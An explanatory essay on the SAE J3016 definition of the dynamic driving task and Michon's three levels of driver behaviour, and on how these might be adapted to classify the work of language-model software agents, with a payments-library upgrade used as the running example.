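# The dynamic driving task and its analogue for software agents

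## What the dynamic driving task is and what a software agent does

The dynamic driving task (DDT) is the part of driving that takes place on the road, such as steering, braking, watching the traffic and deciding when to overtake. It doesn't include choosing where and when to go. The term comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, issued the first version in January 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

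The scale's levels differ mainly in how much of the DDT the system performs and how much is left to a person, so a comparable scale for software agents needs a counterpart to the DDT. A software agent is a program, here built on a language model, that pursues an assigned task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. It is not obvious which parts of its work correspond to driving and which to trip planning.

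### The task and its six subtasks

SAE International defines the dynamic driving task (DDT) as every "real-time" function, whether operational or tactical, that driving a vehicle in road traffic requires. The definition excludes strategic functions, such as trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints. The terms "operational", "tactical" and "strategic" go back to a 1985 paper on driver behaviour by J. A. Michon. Operational effort covers split-second actions, such as steering slightly to stay in lane. Tactical effort covers choices made while driving, such as whether to change lanes or what speed to hold. Strategic effort covers decisions about whether, when and where to travel, and by what route.

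The definition lists six subtasks and labels each of them:

1. Lateral motion control, which means steering (operational).
2. Longitudinal motion control, which means accelerating and slowing down (operational).
3. Monitoring the driving environment: detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response (operational and tactical).
4. Carrying out that response (operational and tactical).
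5. Planning manoeuvres (tactical).
6. Making the vehicle easier to notice, with lights, horn, signals or gestures (tactical).

Monitoring and response are together called object and event detection and response (OEDR). FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated mobility, lists the same six subtasks with the same labels and presents the definition as the current consensus.

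The DDT can include functions beyond the six listed, provided they are operational or tactical and are required to operate the vehicle in real time. This general definition is more likely to apply to software agents than the list is, since nothing in an agent's work usefully corresponds to sounding the horn.

To count as driving automation, a system must also perform its share of the DDT on a sustained basis, which SAE International defines as both between and across external events. Automatic emergency braking does not meet this condition because it steps in only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control can hold a speed for hours, but it does not meet the condition either because it does not respond to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to that car, so it meets the condition and is classed as Level 1.

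### Five questions and six levels

The definitions of the levels use three more terms. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day, for which the manufacturer designed a feature. The fallback is what the user or the system does when a failure or a departure from the ODD stops normal performance of the DDT. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state to which the user or the system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

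In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 vehicle that works only within a city centre suffers a system failure. It switches on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help, so the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition. In another example, a Level 3 feature built for freeway traffic jams meets a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and drives round it. This is also a fallback, but the car never reaches a minimal risk condition and doesn't need to. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system may be capable of one but not the other.

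Clause 4 of the standard uses five questions to assign a feature to one of six levels. Does it perform either steering or speed control? Does it perform both at the same time? Does it also perform the OEDR? Does it also perform the fallback? Does an ODD limit it?

| Level | Steering or speed? | Both at once? | Complete OEDR? | Fallback? | ODD limits it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No Driving Automation | No | No | No | No | Not applicable |
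| 1 Driver Assistance | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 Partial Driving Automation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 Conditional Driving Automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 High Driving Automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 Full Driving Automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Features at Levels 1 and 2 detect and respond to some events, but the driver has to supervise the features and handle the remaining events. A Level 3 feature may be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself when there is a clear shoulder beside the road, but it stays at Level 3 as long as it needs a person in other cases within its ODD.

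SAE International warns against reading the table as a ranking of how capable the systems are. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The manufacturer assigns the level to express the division of roles it intends, and a tester cannot establish the level conclusively by experiment. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep at the wheel, the feature is still Level 3 and the user still has the duty to take over.

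None of the five questions concerns strategic functions. The first three divide up the DDT, the fourth is about what happens when normal driving is interrupted, and the fifth is about the conditions. The standard repeats, in a footnote to its summary of the levels, that the DDT does not include choosing destinations or deciding when to travel. Even in the standard's example of a Level 5 vehicle that can use every mapped road in the United States, the user enters the destination. If software also chose the destination, the level would therefore stay the same.

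There is a newer edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which a reseller dates 20 September 2026 and lists at 52 pages, up from 41. It still covers systems that perform part or all of the DDT on a sustained basis, and it still has six levels, but the short descriptions of the levels have changed. Level 2 is now driver support for both steering and speed, with continual supervision by the driver, and Level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions with no human driving needed to mitigate risk. SAE International notes that these descriptions are not the definitions. None of them mentions destinations or timing. ISO's twin document, number 22736, is also being revised, this time as a technical specification. The German standards institute DIN's entry for it, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation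 systems*, says the project began in August 2023. The definitions quoted here are from the 2021 edition, and some clauses may be worded differently in the new one.

### The agent loop

Suppose a company's web shop charges customers' cards through a payments library, a package of code that another firm maintains, and the shop's version is badly out of date. On Monday the company asks an agent to upgrade the library by Friday without interrupting sales. The company is usually called the principal, the party the agent works for. The agent has tools to search and edit the shop's code, run commands and automated tests, and release a new version to the live site.

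Such an agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers often call the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and the harness can act on the outside world. The two work in a loop.

The harness first combines the company's request, any standing rules and a description of each tool into a single text and passes it to the model. The model's output may include reasoning about the job, and in most rounds it also includes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here the first call might be a search for every file that uses the payments library.

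The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness picks out the request, checks whether the agent has permission (some harnesses require a person to approve certain actions first) and runs the tool. It then appends the result, say a list of fourteen files, to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and produces the next step, perhaps a call that fetches the library's release notes. Later steps edit the code and then run the tests. Two tests fail because the new version renames the function that issues refunds. The harness appends the error message to the text like any other result, and the model then produces a corrected edit.

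The loop can run for hundreds of rounds. It normally stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a report that the upgrade is live and all tests pass. The basic loop has no separate check that this report is true. The loop can also stop because the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or because a person interrupts.

An agent running this loop would seem to meet the standard's criterion for sustained performance, because it continues both after a failed test and when nothing goes wrong. A code editor that offers to complete the current line does not meet the criterion, and in this respect it is closer to emergency braking than to adaptive cruise control.

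The match with "real-time" is looser. A car keeps moving between corrections, so a late decision is itself dangerous. The agent does nothing between rounds, which is harmless for most of the upgrade because its edits are in a copy of the code that no customer uses. Once the new version is live, a delay can cause harm, because customers keep making payments while the model generates its next output.

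The other terms have rough counterparts too. An ODD for this agent might be code with thorough automated tests and a staging copy of the shop, where mistakes do no harm. As a fallback, an engineer might take over the job, or the agent might undo its own changes. The minimal risk condition in this example is a stable state in which the old library is back in place and payments work. Stopping may not be enough to reach it, because an agent that stops halfway through the release may leave a checkout page that calls functions that no longer exist. The agent may need to take several more steps first, much as a car in the fast lane has to keep driving until it can park on the shoulder.

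### Which part is the driving?

Some parts of the upgrade are easy to classify. Changing a line of code or running a single command looks operational, like a small turn of the steering wheel. Deciding to deal with refunds before the checkout page looks tactical. The company's decisions to upgrade the library, set the Friday deadline and rule out any interruption of sales look like the passenger's choice of a destination and an arrival time.

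Other decisions are harder to classify from the instruction, and readers will disagree about whether they are manoeuvres within the trip or changes to the trip. The agent could move to the newest version of the library or to an older one that the supplier still maintains. It could release on Wednesday night or Thursday morning. The new version might drop a payment method that one customer in a hundred uses. Whether losing those sales counts as an interruption depends on what the company meant, and the company may not have thought about it.

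It is also unclear whether deciding the order of the steps is strategic or tactical. SAE International classes the choice of route as strategic, along with the choice of destination. An agent that plans the whole upgrade before it has touched a file is doing something at least as similar to choosing a route as to changing lanes, which is tactical. If that plan counts as tactical, the analogy treats as tactical a function that SAE International treats as strategic. If it counts as strategic, a scale modelled on J3016 would leave out much of what people value in agents.

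In a car, the steering wheel and the navigation screen are separate devices, and a driver can hand over one while keeping the other. In the agent loop, correcting a misspelt name and releasing a new checkout page are both tool calls in the same format from the same model, so the agent's mechanism does not show where to divide the work. That requires analysing the work itself to decide which parts of the upgrade correspond to driving and which correspond to choosing the trip.

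## Michon's three levels of driving and their adoption by J3016

The boundary of the dynamic driving task (DDT) follows a division that the Dutch psychologist John Michon used to describe human drivers. Michon wanted to improve the psychology of driving, and a committee of engineers later used his division to set the scope of J3016. An analogy with software agents draws on both the psychology and the standard, so it helps to know which features of the DDT come from each. Michon's levels describe the driver's task and are separate from J3016's six levels of automation.

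### The 1985 chapter

In *A critical view of driver behaviour models* (1985), a chapter written for a General Motors symposium in September 1984, Michon complained that research on drivers had run short of new ideas. He suspected that the shortage of ideas had caused a shortage of research money, rather than the other way around. Psychologists had spent the previous fifteen years learning to model mental processes such as memory and planning, a change known as the cognitive revolution, but in his view it had hardly affected driver research.

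Michon reviewed the main families of driver model, including task analysis, linear control models and models of how drivers cope with risk. In a 1970 task analysis, A. J. McKnight and B. B. Adams had broken driving down into more than 1,700 elementary subtasks, mainly for use in driver education. Kuiken and Heijer (1995), in *Driver support systems and traffic safety*, object that such a list covers what an observer can see a driver do but leaves out how the driver does it. In linear control models, steering is continuous error correction, in which the driver sees the car drift and turns the wheel back. The risk models include Gerald Wilde's theory that drivers adjust their behaviour to keep risk near a level they accept. On that theory, a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely.

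Michon himself proposed writing driver models as production systems, which are sets of if-then rules like those the psychologist John R. Anderson used to simulate thinking. For example, one rule might be to start overtaking if the car ahead is slow and the next lane is clear. The three levels were a way to organise the driver's task before modelling it.

| Level | What the driver does | Time constant | What it sets for the level below |
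|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (planning) | Decides on the trip, the means of transport and the route, and weighs the costs and risks | Long | A route and speeds to aim for |
| Tactical (manoeuvring) | Overtakes, turns, accepts a gap in traffic, avoids an obstacle | Seconds | The path and speed that the manoeuvre needs |
| Operational (control) | Steers, brakes and accelerates, mostly automatically | Milliseconds | Nothing |

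The time constant is roughly how quickly the activity at a level responds to change. It differs from the time a decision takes, since a driver can choose the motorway in a minute and stay on it for an hour. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, gives durations for its own four-level model: targeting (setting the goal) takes minutes and mostly happens before the journey, monitoring lasts from ten minutes to the whole trip, regulating takes between a second and a minute, and tracking takes less than a second. These durations agree with Michon's at the lowest level, but the model divides the slower activities differently.

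In Michon's scheme, manoeuvres have to meet criteria that follow from the driver's plan, and the outcome of a manoeuvre can make the driver revise the plan. Michon called the levels loosely coupled because most of what happens at one level needs no attention at another.

### Earlier divisions and the place of the route

The hierarchy predates 1985. Kuiken and Heijer credit it to Michon's inaugural lecture of 1971 and to a 1979 study of route planning by W. H. Janssen. They say it grew out of research on automatic and controlled mental processes, but the main papers they cite for that research date from 1977, so this cannot fully explain its origin. Also in 1971, T. M. Allen and colleagues in the United States divided driving into macro-performance, situational performance and micro-performance, which correspond roughly to planning the trip, dealing with the road and traffic, and controlling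 the car. In Germany, Edmund Donges used the terms navigation, guidance and stabilisation. By September 1985, Moraal (1985) could describe the strategic, tactical and operational hierarchy in *Drivers' perception and traffic engineering* as "a general way of classifying driver behaviour".

These authors largely agree about the bottom of the hierarchy, where the driver steers and controls speed, but they agree less about where the route belongs. Griep's *Analysis of the driving task* (1972) used four levels, with the choice of destination and means of transport at the top and the choice of route on a separate level beneath it. Tanida and Pöppel put the whole drive to its goal on a strategic level and the sequence of milestones along the way on a "segmented tactical level", with overtaking and lane keeping lower down. Michon put both the trip and the route on his strategic level, and J3016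 does the same.

This disagreement matters for agents because an agent's plan of work is the function that most resembles a route. If J3016 had followed Griep, it could have drawn the boundary above the route, and an agent's plan would then have fallen inside the task without straining the analogy. The psychology of driving does not settle which boundary is right.

### One drive and a missed exit

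Suppose a woman has to reach an airport by ten. At home she decides to drive instead of taking the train, to leave at nine and to follow the motorway to exit 14. These strategic decisions give her criteria for the drive: average about 110 km/h on the motorway and be in the right-hand lane at exit 14.

Two kilometres before the exit, she comes up behind a slow lorry. At her speed she has a little over a minute left, and she makes the tactical decision to overtake. This helps her meet her criterion for speed but risks her criterion for the lane. It also determines what she has to do with the wheel and pedals, which is to move one lane to the left, hold her speed and stay clear of the lorry. A gust pushes the car sideways as she passes, and she corrects it in half a second, probably without noticing. Because the correction works, she has no reason to reconsider the manoeuvre.

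Two more lorries are driving nose to tail in front of the first, and she passes the exit without finding a gap. Her steering has been faultless, but the manoeuvre has failed, and no other manoeuvre can get her to the exit because she cannot reverse on a motorway. She has to go back to the strategic level. The next exit is nine kilometres away, and driving there and back will add about ten minutes. She can still catch her flight, so she picks the new route, which gives her a new exit to aim for.

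She has changed the route but kept the goal. If the next exit had been fifty kilometres away, she might have had to give up the flight and book another, which would have changed the goal too. Michon's strategic level includes both decisions, although they require different information. Navigation software can make the first. Stolz (2020), in *Automated Driving*, describes a route planner that recalculates whenever the car leaves its route. To make the second, the software would need information about why she is travelling and how a later flight would affect her.

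The payments upgrade could go wrong in the same two ways. If a test shows that the checkout page depends on the refund code, the agent can reorder its steps and still finish by Friday. If the supplier has withdrawn the new version, reordering them won't help, and someone has to decide what the company wants instead.

### Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour

Writers on driving often compare Michon's levels with those of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators. Rasmussen distinguished between skill-based behaviour (highly practised routines), rule-based behaviour (recognising a situation and applying a known procedure) and knowledge-based behaviour (working out a new way of coping). Kuiken and Heijer see close parallels between the two schemes. The parallel holds for a typical experienced driver, since steering is usually skill-based and planning a trip often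 takes thought.

It fails in other cases, because Rasmussen classified how a person controls an act and Michon classified what the act is for. Any of Michon's levels can go with any of Rasmussen's:

| | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Setting off for work by the usual road | Taking the ring road because it is Friday | Finding a way round a flooded town |
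| Tactical | Merging at a junction used every day | Giving way at a roundabout | Getting past an overturned lorry |
| Operational | Staying in lane | Braking gently after a sign warns of ice | A learner working out how to use the clutch |

Changing gear is an operational function for both a learner and an experienced driver, but only the learner has to think about it. The Dutch psychologist Jan Theeuwes later treated the two classifications as separate dimensions of a single model.

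The distinction matters for agents because the amount of reasoning before a decision does not show whether the decision was operational or strategic. A language model may reason at length before it corrects one line of code, and it may choose between two versions of a library with no visible reasoning. The amount of reasoning is closer to Rasmussen's subject than to Michon's.

### What J3016 changed

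Michon moved from describing drivers to helping them. He recounts that his work on the driving task culminated in the early 1990s in Generic Intelligent Driver Support, a European project that set out requirements for an electronic co-driver. The co-driver would inform, advise and warn the driver, and intervene in some critical situations. Such a system can help at every level, including the choice of route. J3016 uses the levels for a different purpose, to mark the limits of the standard's scope.

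Michon's strategic level helps to explain what happens at the levels below it, as the missed exit shows. SAE International adopts his three kinds of effort in clause 8.11 of J3016, but uses the strategic one mainly to show what the dynamic driving task (DDT) excludes.

A person or a machine can now perform the same functions, but some of the wording still fits only people. SAE International says operational reactions can be considered "pre-cognitive or innate". This is an odd description even of human steering, which people learn through practice, and it has no clear meaning for software. The usable part of the definition is the function, such as keeping the vehicle in its lane. A definition for agents would also have to name functions, such as making a single edit, and leave out how the model carries them out.

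The standard's diagram, captioned as a schematic and "not a control diagram", shows the driving task as nested loops. According to the accompanying note, Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop, Level 2 automates all of it, and Levels 3 to 5 automate both inner loops. Strategic decisions, the top level of Michon's hierarchy, lie outside these two loops, so in the diagram no level of automation includes them.

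*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi et al., 2026) mentions recent vehicle regulations for hands-off Level 2 systems that may start a lane change themselves. Changing lanes is a tactical decision, so such a system takes on part of the second loop, but it stays at Level 2 because the driver still has to supervise it. The numbered levels therefore depend on who has to watch the road and step in, and they only roughly follow the order of Michon's levels. Likewise, an agent that made most of the tactical decisions in the payments upgrade while an engineer checked each one would not reach the equivalent of Level 3 on that basis alone.

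J3016 classifies monitoring as both operational and tactical. Keeping in lane requires the driver or system to detect the lane markings, and SAE International counts that detection as part of steering control, which is operational. Seeing brake lights far ahead and moving over early is tactical. The overlap causes no trouble in the standard because both levels are part of the DDT, so nobody has to decide which level a given observation belongs to.

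However, J3016 doesn't label any monitoring as strategic. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that a driver may monitor the fuel and the expected time of arrival while overtaking. Noticing that one will miss the flight is also monitoring, but it doesn't obviously belong to any of the six subtasks. This gap is larger for an agent. If the agent reads in the release notes that the supplier will abandon the payments library next month, the company would want to know, even though this affects whether the upgrade is worth doing rather than how to do it.

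SAE International warns that "strategic", "tactical" and "operational" may have different meanings in other contexts. In military usage, for example, the operational level lies between the tactical and the strategic. J3016's own wording can also confuse readers, because to "operate" a vehicle includes both operational and tactical effort. Anyone who applies these words to agents has to say which meaning they intend, particularly since software companies use "operations" for all the work of keeping a live site running.

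### A framework with few predictions

Michon's three levels alone do not make predictions, as a theory of driving would. For example, they do not predict when a driver stops looking for a gap and starts to reconsider the route. Michon recognized this and, in a passage that Hollnagel and colleagues quote, asked for a model that would also let control "switch from one level to the other at the appropriate points in time". He intended his production systems to provide this mechanism.

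In *Explanatory Pitfalls and Rule-Based Driver Models* (1989), Michon separated explanations that refer to drivers' intentions, which usually describe drivers in the aggregate, from explanations of how one driver processes information. He warned that researchers who mix the two risk circular arguments and homunculi, imaginary little people inside the head who do the work that needs explaining. Saying that the woman's strategic level chose a new route doesn't explain how she chose it. Likewise, saying that an agent's "planner" decided to release on Wednesday doesn't explain the decision, unless the program has a separate component of that name.

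There is correspondingly little evidence for the levels. Kuiken and Heijer recommend counting navigational, manoeuvring and control errors separately when researchers test a driver support system, so that a test of a route-guidance device, for instance, would record any reduction in wrong turns. This is a sensible way to organise measurements, but fewer wrong turns would not show that drivers' minds work on three levels. The Federal Highway Administration's *Cognitive Models*, which draws on research in Finland, the Netherlands and France, acknowledges that the methods and data then available showed what drivers do but not why. It seems fairest to call Michon's hierarchy a framework for sorting functions and asking how they affect each other.

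Kim and colleagues criticise the conceptual basis of J3016 on other grounds. They argue that a single number from 0 to 5 combines what a system can do, and where, with what the person has to do, and they would describe these separately. Their main evidence is one three-hour workshop with seven experts living in Europe, supported by examples from the media and from owners' manuals. That is too little to show how widely people share the complaint, but the standard's definitions do combine these things. The criticism concerns the six levels of automation and does not depend on whether Michon's three levels are sound.

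Hollnagel and colleagues criticise Michon's hierarchy. They argue that if control switches between levels, it is on only one level at a time, whereas a real driver holds the lane, overtakes and thinks about the arrival time all at once. The sentence they quote suggests such switching, although a hierarchy of tasks need not imply it. Their own model has four control loops that run simultaneously, and disturbances spread between them. For example, a new arrival time can lead to riskier manoeuvres, and a safety system that cuts in can upset the driver's regulation of speed and position. They present the model as qualitative and report no measurements of drivers, so their case against Michon's version is theoretical rather than experimental.

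Levels that interact in this way can still be distinct. The woman's flight time made her overtake the lorry, but booking a flight and changing lanes are different kinds of decision. However, the interaction makes it harder to judge the lower levels by themselves. If she had hit the lorry, an investigator would look at her steering and her decision to overtake, and might also ask why she left home so late. Similarly, an agent that skips some tests on Thursday night has made a poor tactical choice, but the company's Friday deadline partly explains it.

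The time constants in Michon's scheme transfer to agents less well than its other features. A round of the agent loop may take a few seconds whether the model fixes a spelling mistake or abandons half its plan, so speed does not distinguish the levels. The relation between the levels transfers better. One decision is higher than another if it sets the criteria that the other has to meet. For example, a Friday deadline constrains the order of the steps, which constrains the next edit. But a long job can have ten such layers between the company's request and a single edit, and this relation only ranks them, without showing where the tactical level ends.

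## Why destinations, routes and timing lie outside the task

SAE International explains in one sentence of J3016 (clause 8.10) why it leaves Michon's strategic level out of the dynamic driving task (DDT), but some of the standard's own examples are hard to reconcile with that reason.

### The stated reason

According to clause 8.10, decisions about whether, when and where to go, and how to get there, fall outside the DDT because they are "user-determined aspects of the broader driving task". This is true even when software makes part of the decision. If a driver follows a navigation app's directions, SAE International still counts the route as the driver's choice.

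Destinations, routes and timing lie outside the task because the user has the final say over them. The exclusion doesn't depend on how hard a decision is or whether a machine could make it. The wording is cautious: these decisions "are considered" user-determined, and clause 8.1 describes the whole taxonomy as a convention based on reasoned agreement.

Clause 7.1.1 offers some support. In it, SAE International explains why it avoids the word "autonomous" for an automated driving system (ADS), its name for a system at Levels 3 to 5. In law, autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE argues that even the most advanced ADS lacks this capacity because it runs on algorithms and otherwise obeys its users' commands. The clause is about vocabulary and doesn't mention the limits of the DDT, but passengers' commands are mostly about where to go and when, so the two clauses are consistent.

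But only the part about commands helps, because an algorithm also decides when to change lanes, and changing lanes is inside the DDT. The system also doesn't have to follow every command immediately. Under clause 8.9, a passenger can choose the destination, but a Level 4 system driving in a tight high-speed convoy may delay handing over the wheel until it has moved the car clear of the other vehicles.

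J3016 doesn't say that SAE International excluded strategy from the driving task to keep responsibility clear. That would be a natural inference, since the traveller would then answer for setting out in a snowstorm and the manufacturer for how the car handles the snow. But J3016 calls its levels technical rather than legal. Its stated purposes include clarifying the driver's role and helping lawmakers with questions of scope, but these apply to the levels in general and not to the exclusion of strategy.

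A lack of time pressure can't be the whole reason strategic decisions are excluded, although this inference has a better basis in the text than the previous one. The definition of the DDT includes the term "real-time", and clause 8.11 ties the task to a vehicle that is in an active lane of traffic and is moving or about to move. But the woman who missed her exit had to pick a new route at motorway speed, and clause 8.10 would still class her choice as strategic.

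### Cars that find their own way

SAE International's Level 5 vehicle "automatically navigates" to a destination once the user has entered it. Choosing the route is officially the user's job, even though the user may never have looked at the route, so the vehicle's ability to choose one does not count towards Level 5. Read literally, the definition would also include a car that could drive on any road in any weather but needed a passenger to call out every turn.

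Sometimes nobody chooses the route during the trip because the designers have already fixed it. Another example in the standard is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its operational design domain (ODD) consists of the port and the roads on the prescribed route, in daytime only. The roads and hours are therefore part of the feature's description, even though choosing them is not part of the DDT. This is consistent because the exclusion applies to the act of choosing, and the design leaves very little to choose.

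Parking is less clear. The standard describes a shopper who gets out of a car and sends it to find a space in a nearby designated car park. The shopper has chosen the car park, and the car chooses the space where it will stop. SAE International presents this as a Level 4 parking feature and doesn't say whether picking the space is strategic. It would be odd to call it strategic, since picking a space resembles choosing a lane at a toll plaza.

 

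But suppose the shopper had told the car to park anywhere within a mile. The car would then choose between car parks by much the same kind of search, which looks like selecting a destination. What counts as the destination depends on how precisely the user specified it. The company left the agent a similar choice when it asked for an upgrade to its payments library without naming a version.

### Fleets that choose destinations

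Clause 8.10 also covers a harder case, ride-hailing and delivery fleets, in which SAE International says software may automate the timing, the route and "even destination selection". In the standard, dispatching a vehicle means putting it into service without a driver by engaging its ADS. One dispatch can cover a whole day of trips.

For example, a taxi company's fleet software might predict that a concert will end at ten and send an empty car towards the stadium at half past nine. The software chooses the destination, departure time and roads, and nobody at the company knows the car has left. These choices still fall outside the DDT, because the software makes them "in accordance with purposes defined by the user". The user here is the dispatcher or dispatching entity, which can be the company itself.

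The clause first describes the user as deciding where to go, but by the end the user only defines purposes. This shift is the weakest point in the stated reason. If setting a purpose makes every later choice the user's own, then lane changes are the user's choices too, since they also serve the purpose of the trip, and the reason no longer distinguishes a destination from a manoeuvre.

The explanation for the exclusion works for only one of the two cases, the private car and the taxi fleet, but the exclusion itself applies to both. This is because the definition of the DDT classes trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints as strategic, whoever or whatever performs them.

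### Help from a distance

A driverless vehicle sometimes meets a situation it can't handle and needs help from a person elsewhere. SAE International calls this remote assistance and defines it in clause 3.23 as information or advice that helps the vehicle continue its trip. The remote assistant may give the automated driving system "revised goals and/or tasks", but choosing a destination or departure time is dispatching, even when the same person does both jobs.

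J3016 doesn't define "goals", but its examples suggest that they are local. In one, a vehicle can't get past unannounced roadworks and the assistant supplies a new pathway around them, so the goal is presumably a point on the far side. This reading fits the rest of the standard as long as the pathway stays close to the roadworks. A pathway through several side streets begins to look like a new route, which clause 8.10 treats as strategic. Clause 3.23 rules out destinations and departure times but doesn't mention routes, so the standard leaves open whether an assistant who sends the car down another road is assisting or dispatching.

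In the other example, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Recognising and classifying objects is one of the six subtasks of the DDT, and here a person has done it. Yet the standard holds that the ADS performs the complete DDT even when it receives help. One defence is that the person gives advice and the ADS still decides how to move, but the vehicle would have stayed where it was without that person's judgment.

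Rerouting by the police is handled differently at Level 3. In SAE International's example, emergency workers direct traffic to an exit after a serious crash, and the ADS asks the person in the driver's seat to take over, who then performs the fallback by driving manually. Following the workers' signals is tactical and choosing a way onward from the exit is strategic, but there is no need to separate them in this example because the person does both.

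### Stopping before the destination

At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS can end a trip early. SAE International classifies this as part of the fallback, although deciding to end a trip seems very similar to deciding whether to make one.

A Level 5 vehicle in a white-out snowstorm may pull over and wait for the weather to clear, so it arrives later. After some kinds of failure, a Level 4 or 5 vehicle may drive back to a dispatching facility, which changes where the trip ends. A person who turned round and went home would be making a strategic decision.

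The best defence of the classification is that the ADS has no purpose of its own. Its designers decided in advance what it would do after a failure, and it abandons the user's destination only for safety. Even so, the fallback counts towards the system's level. No other act that changes the trip does, and a system that could never abandon the user's destination would not qualify for Level 4.

### What the level leaves unknown

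Because strategic functions don't affect the level, two vehicles at the same level can differ completely in how much of the strategy their software handles. The standard's Level 4 examples include a campus vehicle that follows a route its dispatcher specified and a delivery vehicle whose dispatcher specifies the roads but not necessarily the route. The table adds the taxi from the concert and two private cars, with details filled in for illustration.

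| Vehicle | Level | Who or what picks the destination? | The route? | The departure time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car with a navigation app | 0 | Driver | App | Driver |
| Campus shuttle on a set route | 4 | Dispatcher | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |
| Empty taxi sent towards a concert | 4 | Fleet software | Fleet software | Fleet software |
| Private car that can drive anywhere | 5 | Owner | Car | Owner |

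The shuttle and the taxi are at the same level but differ in each of the last three columns, and the Level 0 car has more of its strategy automated than the shuttle does. SAE International says that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both its level and its ODD, but a reader still can't tell from these who chose the trip. This rarely matters for a passenger car, because the answer is usually obvious. It may be much less obvious for a software agent, though whether a scale for agents should treat goals in the same way is a separate question.

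### The exclusion in law

Some lawmakers copied the exclusion almost word for word. Law Insider's *Entire dynamic driving task definition* reproduces wording found in the Texas Transportation Code. The definition covers the operational and tactical aspects of operating a vehicle and excludes "strategic aspects, including determining destinations or waypoints". Unlike J3016, it classifies monitoring the road as purely operational and responding to events as purely tactical, but this doesn't change what the task includes.

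In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act's criteria are whether equipment or a person is controlling the vehicle and whether anyone is monitoring it in order to step in immediately, rather than J3016's levels. Someone who only picks the destination is neither controlling nor monitoring the vehicle, so the result is close to J3016's without the three-part vocabulary.

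The newest rules come from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). On 24 June 2026 it adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Countries approved identical rules in two votes because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards, AFP reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

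Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month, while François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the proposal, told AFP he expected January 2027. The vote doesn't by itself change domestic law in the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting the rules and can decline by written notice.

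The UN definition is shorter than J3016's and doesn't mention strategic functions. A glossary entry in UNECE's *Wrap-up of the 19th (February 2026) session* (2026), from the last months of drafting, defines the DDT as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". The draft that the working party adopted in January had the same scope. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an active system performs the full tactical and operational functions.

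Leaving out any mention of strategic functions probably changes little, since the definition covers only operational and tactical functions anyway. But the shorter text also drops J3016's examples of strategic functions, which settle the case of the taxi fleet. An inspector deciding whether rerouting in traffic belongs to the DDT has only the words "real-time" and "tactical" as guidance.

In *Clarification of "real-time" as used in definitions of tactical and operational functions* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, asked for confirmation that a system may combine live sensor data with other information, such as maps, in real-time planning. They weren't asking to bring routes into the DDT, but their request shows that "real-time" is a less precise boundary than it first appears.

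### Duties that are not driving

A driver has duties that are neither strategic nor part of the DDT, such as making sure children wear seat belts, securing a load and helping after a crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a scale built on the DDT leaves such duties unassigned. He has proposed sorting vehicles by what the person remains responsible for. One of his categories covers vehicles that do all the driving while a person still looks after other aspects of safety.

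The difficulty appears in one of SAE International's own examples, where an owner sends an empty Level 5 car to the airport to collect several family members, who are all passengers on the way home. Suppose the car scrapes a parked van on the way there. The ADS can stop, but somebody has to give the van's owner a name and an insurer. Or suppose a child unbuckles a seat belt on the way back. The adults in the car would probably deal with it, but J3016 defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, and Level 5 gives them no duty to act.

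J3016 gives a partial answer. The driver or dispatcher verifies that the vehicle is ready before engaging the ADS. For driverless fleets, J3016 also lists functions such as managing emergencies, repairing vehicles and dealing with the police. However, these are only functions that fleet operations "may include". J3016 doesn't say who must perform them, and a family with one car has no fleet staff to do so.

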